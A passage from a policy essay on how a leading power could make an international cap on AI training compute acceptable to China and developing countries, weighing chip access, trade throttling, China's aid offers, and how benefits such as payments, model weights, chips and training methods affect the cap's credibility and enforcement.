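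The offer works mostly by making states worse off if they stay out. If losing access to chips cut V from 100 points to 70, the promised benefits would need to be worth only 60 at even odds. Dennis and colleagues describe a form of coercion that looks much the same, in which a leading state introduces new trade controls and then offers to relax them in exchange for a deal that protects its advantage. A government in Nairobi would have reason to see certification as a new burden if it could buy chips freely before the agreement, but it might welcome a clear rule if it already needed an American license.

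The Carnegie Endowment recommended a similar trade in 2025. It wanted the US government to keep a system of country tiers, treat India, Israel and Poland more favorably, and use chips as leverage in deals with states that could align with either power.

Chips are a weaker reward for China, whose government doesn't want to depend on American ones. In autumn 2025 its internet regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the American plan to keep China reliant on US technology conflicts with Beijing's push for self-reliance. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) goes further, claiming that China doesn't want the chips at all. That isn't true of every Chinese company, since some have gone to great trouble to get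 them.

Washington has also changed its terms too often for a promise of chips to be very convincing. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The president had first asked for 20 percent. By December the administration was also allowing sales of the more capable H200, and in November 2026 it tightened the chip rules again. A Chinese official asked to give up a training program in return for ten years of chip deliveries would have to guess what the terms would be in year three.

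### Pressure for a mutual deal

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place, and they would rely more openly on pressure. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests the exchange: the United States would give up measures that hold back Chinese AI if China agreed to a slower pace. Their earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), was friendlier in tone. It called collaboration with China the rational American response after DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1.

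In the example, China would join without any promised benefits only if throttling cut V from 100 to 40. A smaller cut could be enough if Washington also offered benefits, and ending the throttling would itself be one. But a mutual slowdown would still begin with China behind. It would answer the complaint about permanent second place only if Chinese companies could catch up during the slowdown, or if the deal ended while they still had a fair chance.

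Throttling could also have the opposite effect. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter export controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort by deepening the dependence China is trying to escape. If American pressure halved China's chance of catching up but made catching up twice as valuable to Beijing, V would not change.

Either government could break the deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety, but has long wanted a dialogue. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. On this view, restraint is rational for each side only when it is confident enough that the other is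 holding back too. The Center for American Progress likewise based its case for talks on mutual self-interest.

Good inspections of American companies may therefore be worth more to China than a package of benefits. If inspections made Beijing confident that the United States was obeying the cap, and this raised R from 40 points to 70, the benefits China needed at even odds would fall from 120 to 60. If throttling continued after the deal, Beijing would lose much of that confidence.

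### What China has offered other countries

China could receive shared benefits, but it is also a competing donor. Twenty-nine countries agreed on July 16, 2026, to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body that will be based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

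The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) adds that China will set up centers for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China will also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

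These offers are useful but small. If China divided the 5,000 places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, each would get about seven a year. A weather warning system could save many lives in Mozambique without giving its government any more influence over frontier AI.

Most of the package has been promised but not yet delivered. By November 10 the organization had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization was still preparing to become fully operational. China does not seem to have published how many of the training places people have taken up, or how many of the 30 countries now use the weather system.

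China has already delivered something larger through its open models. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts their total downloads at more than 10 billion. Many of these are probably repeat downloads by automated systems, so there must be far fewer users.

None of the announced offers requires a country to accept a limit on training, so they are not compensation for a cap. They could make a cap harder to compensate for, because a government that already gets courses, weather warnings and free models from China would count only what a treaty added. The United States and its allies would have to offer something better or persuade China to make its own help conditional on the cap.

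### Benefits that a leader can withdraw

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that benefit-sharing may make recipients dependent and strengthen the two leading powers. They point to its poor record in other fields. Countries that supply genetic material for medical research usually don't get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. The UN wanted space exploration to benefit all of humanity, but poorer countries have gained little from it. AI also has fewer middle-sized donors than foreign aid does, so a recipient may have to choose between the United States and China.

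The June cutoff showed how fast access can end. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 only three days earlier, according to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*. The withdrawal lasted twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Although a student can wait that long for a chatbot, a hospital that had replaced its triage staff with an AI service could not.

Still, access that can end is often better than no access. Many countries would buy American or Chinese services with or without a treaty, so a lower price may not make them much more dependent. Suppliers can also depend on their customers. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so cutting India off would cost the company a great deal, but Malawi has no such protection.

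We can judge whether a deal deepens a country's dependence by what the country would have left if its access ended. A country that had used the years of access to train doctors and engineers and build power lines would be better off than when it signed, but one that had closed its only AI laboratory in return for subsidized subscriptions would be worse off. A deal over a cap is likely to leave the follower worse off in this way, because the follower gives up its training program now and the leader provides the benefits later. Contract terms can add to the problem. Dennis and colleagues write that many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's credit scheme came with restrictive patent or copyright terms, which made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

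### Making the promise believable

Payment in advance is the simplest remedy, because the follower doesn't have to guess whether the money will arrive. In the example, paying 30 points at signing would cut the promise the leader has to make from 120 points to 60, and paying 60 would remove the need for a promise.

If the leader paid everything up front, it would bear the risk, since the follower could take the money and start training anyway. Installments would divide the risk. If the leader pays at the start of each year and inspectors check compliance during it, neither side can lose much more than a year's payment. The follower also faces less risk if it receives a finished power line rather than shares in a fund, because the power line is much harder to take back. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and they could do the same to a fund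 in New York that held a follower's AI shares. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow tools for health or farming, because these carry little risk and would be useful even if the larger bargain failed.

Companies' promises are even weaker. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and planned to pass the excess to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly preparing to abandon that structure to attract more investment.

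A follower could also insist on holding the hardware or the weights itself, because the US government can order a company to close an account within days but cannot delete a model from servers in Nairobi. This protection would weaken as chips break and go out of date, and a model that was excellent in 2026 may be mediocre by 2030 if the leaders keep improving theirs. Local copies would keep their value longer under a strict cap because new models would improve more slowly.

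A vote in the governing body would let followers block changes to the terms, such as a decision to end the payments or lower the cap. But if a leader ignored the result, followers could not force it to hand over chips or keep a service running. Even a seat would be new for many governments. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

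Followers need a way to respond if the benefits stop. Negotiators could write a clause that suspends a follower's obligations in that case, a stronger version of the protection in the ozone treaty. In the example, the threat to leave is believable at first, because a follower that receives nothing gets 40 points by obeying the cap and 100 by trying to catch up.

But that threat weakens over time. After ten years under a strict cap, the follower's best engineers may have moved abroad and its chips may be obsolete. If V had fallen to 30, the follower would stay in the treaty even without any benefits, and the leader would know it. A follower that wants its benefits in year ten therefore has to keep its ability to train. This is easier under a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP that allows research than under the MIRI draft, which bans research. The leader would want to be sure that the follower was keeping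 a reserve and not preparing to cheat.

### Benefits that weaken the cap

The benefits that are hardest for a leader to withdraw are often the ones that could do most damage to the cap.

| Benefit | Can the leader take it back? | Effect on the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Money already paid | Rarely | Small, though it can buy chips |
| Narrow tools, such as weather warnings | Sometimes | Very small |
| Access through an API | Within days | Limited, but users can copy the model's abilities |
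| Model weights | No | No new large run, but more places from which thieves can steal a strong model |
| Chips in the follower's territory | Only with remote controls | Large if inspectors can't monitor them |
| Training methods | No | More capability from every FLOP, including in hidden runs |
| A vote | Only by changing the treaty | Depends on how members use it |

Training methods are the hardest benefit to share. If the leader shares a method that halves the FLOP needed for a given capability, the strongest legal model need not become more capable, because the leader already uses the method. But sharing it would let a secret run on a small cluster achieve what used to take twice the compute, and nobody could reverse the disclosure.

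Sharing technology can also make leaving the treaty more attractive. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which shared technology gives the trailing state a better chance of winning and so tempts it to race. Suppose that every 10 points of shared technology also add 2 points to the value of trying to catch up. Only 8 of the 10 then count in favor of the cap, and the promise must be worth 150 points at even odds instead of 120. Money for hospitals has little or no such effect.

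Chips would be a valuable benefit to share, but a dangerous one. In one data center, 10,000 donated H100s could complete a legal run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. If the owner left the treaty, it could use the same chips for much larger runs. Engineers may eventually be able to build limits into the chips, but Dennis and colleagues say such controls still need a lot of research. If Washington controlled those limits, followers would also depend on its goodwill again.

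The treaty could instead give the keys to an international agency, or spread the 10,000 chips over ten sites. Each site could serve models to hospitals, schools and companies, but would need more than nine months to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run by itself. Inspectors would have to check that nobody linked the sites for training. The recipient could keep its services running if Washington objected, though it would probably need new chips within about five years.
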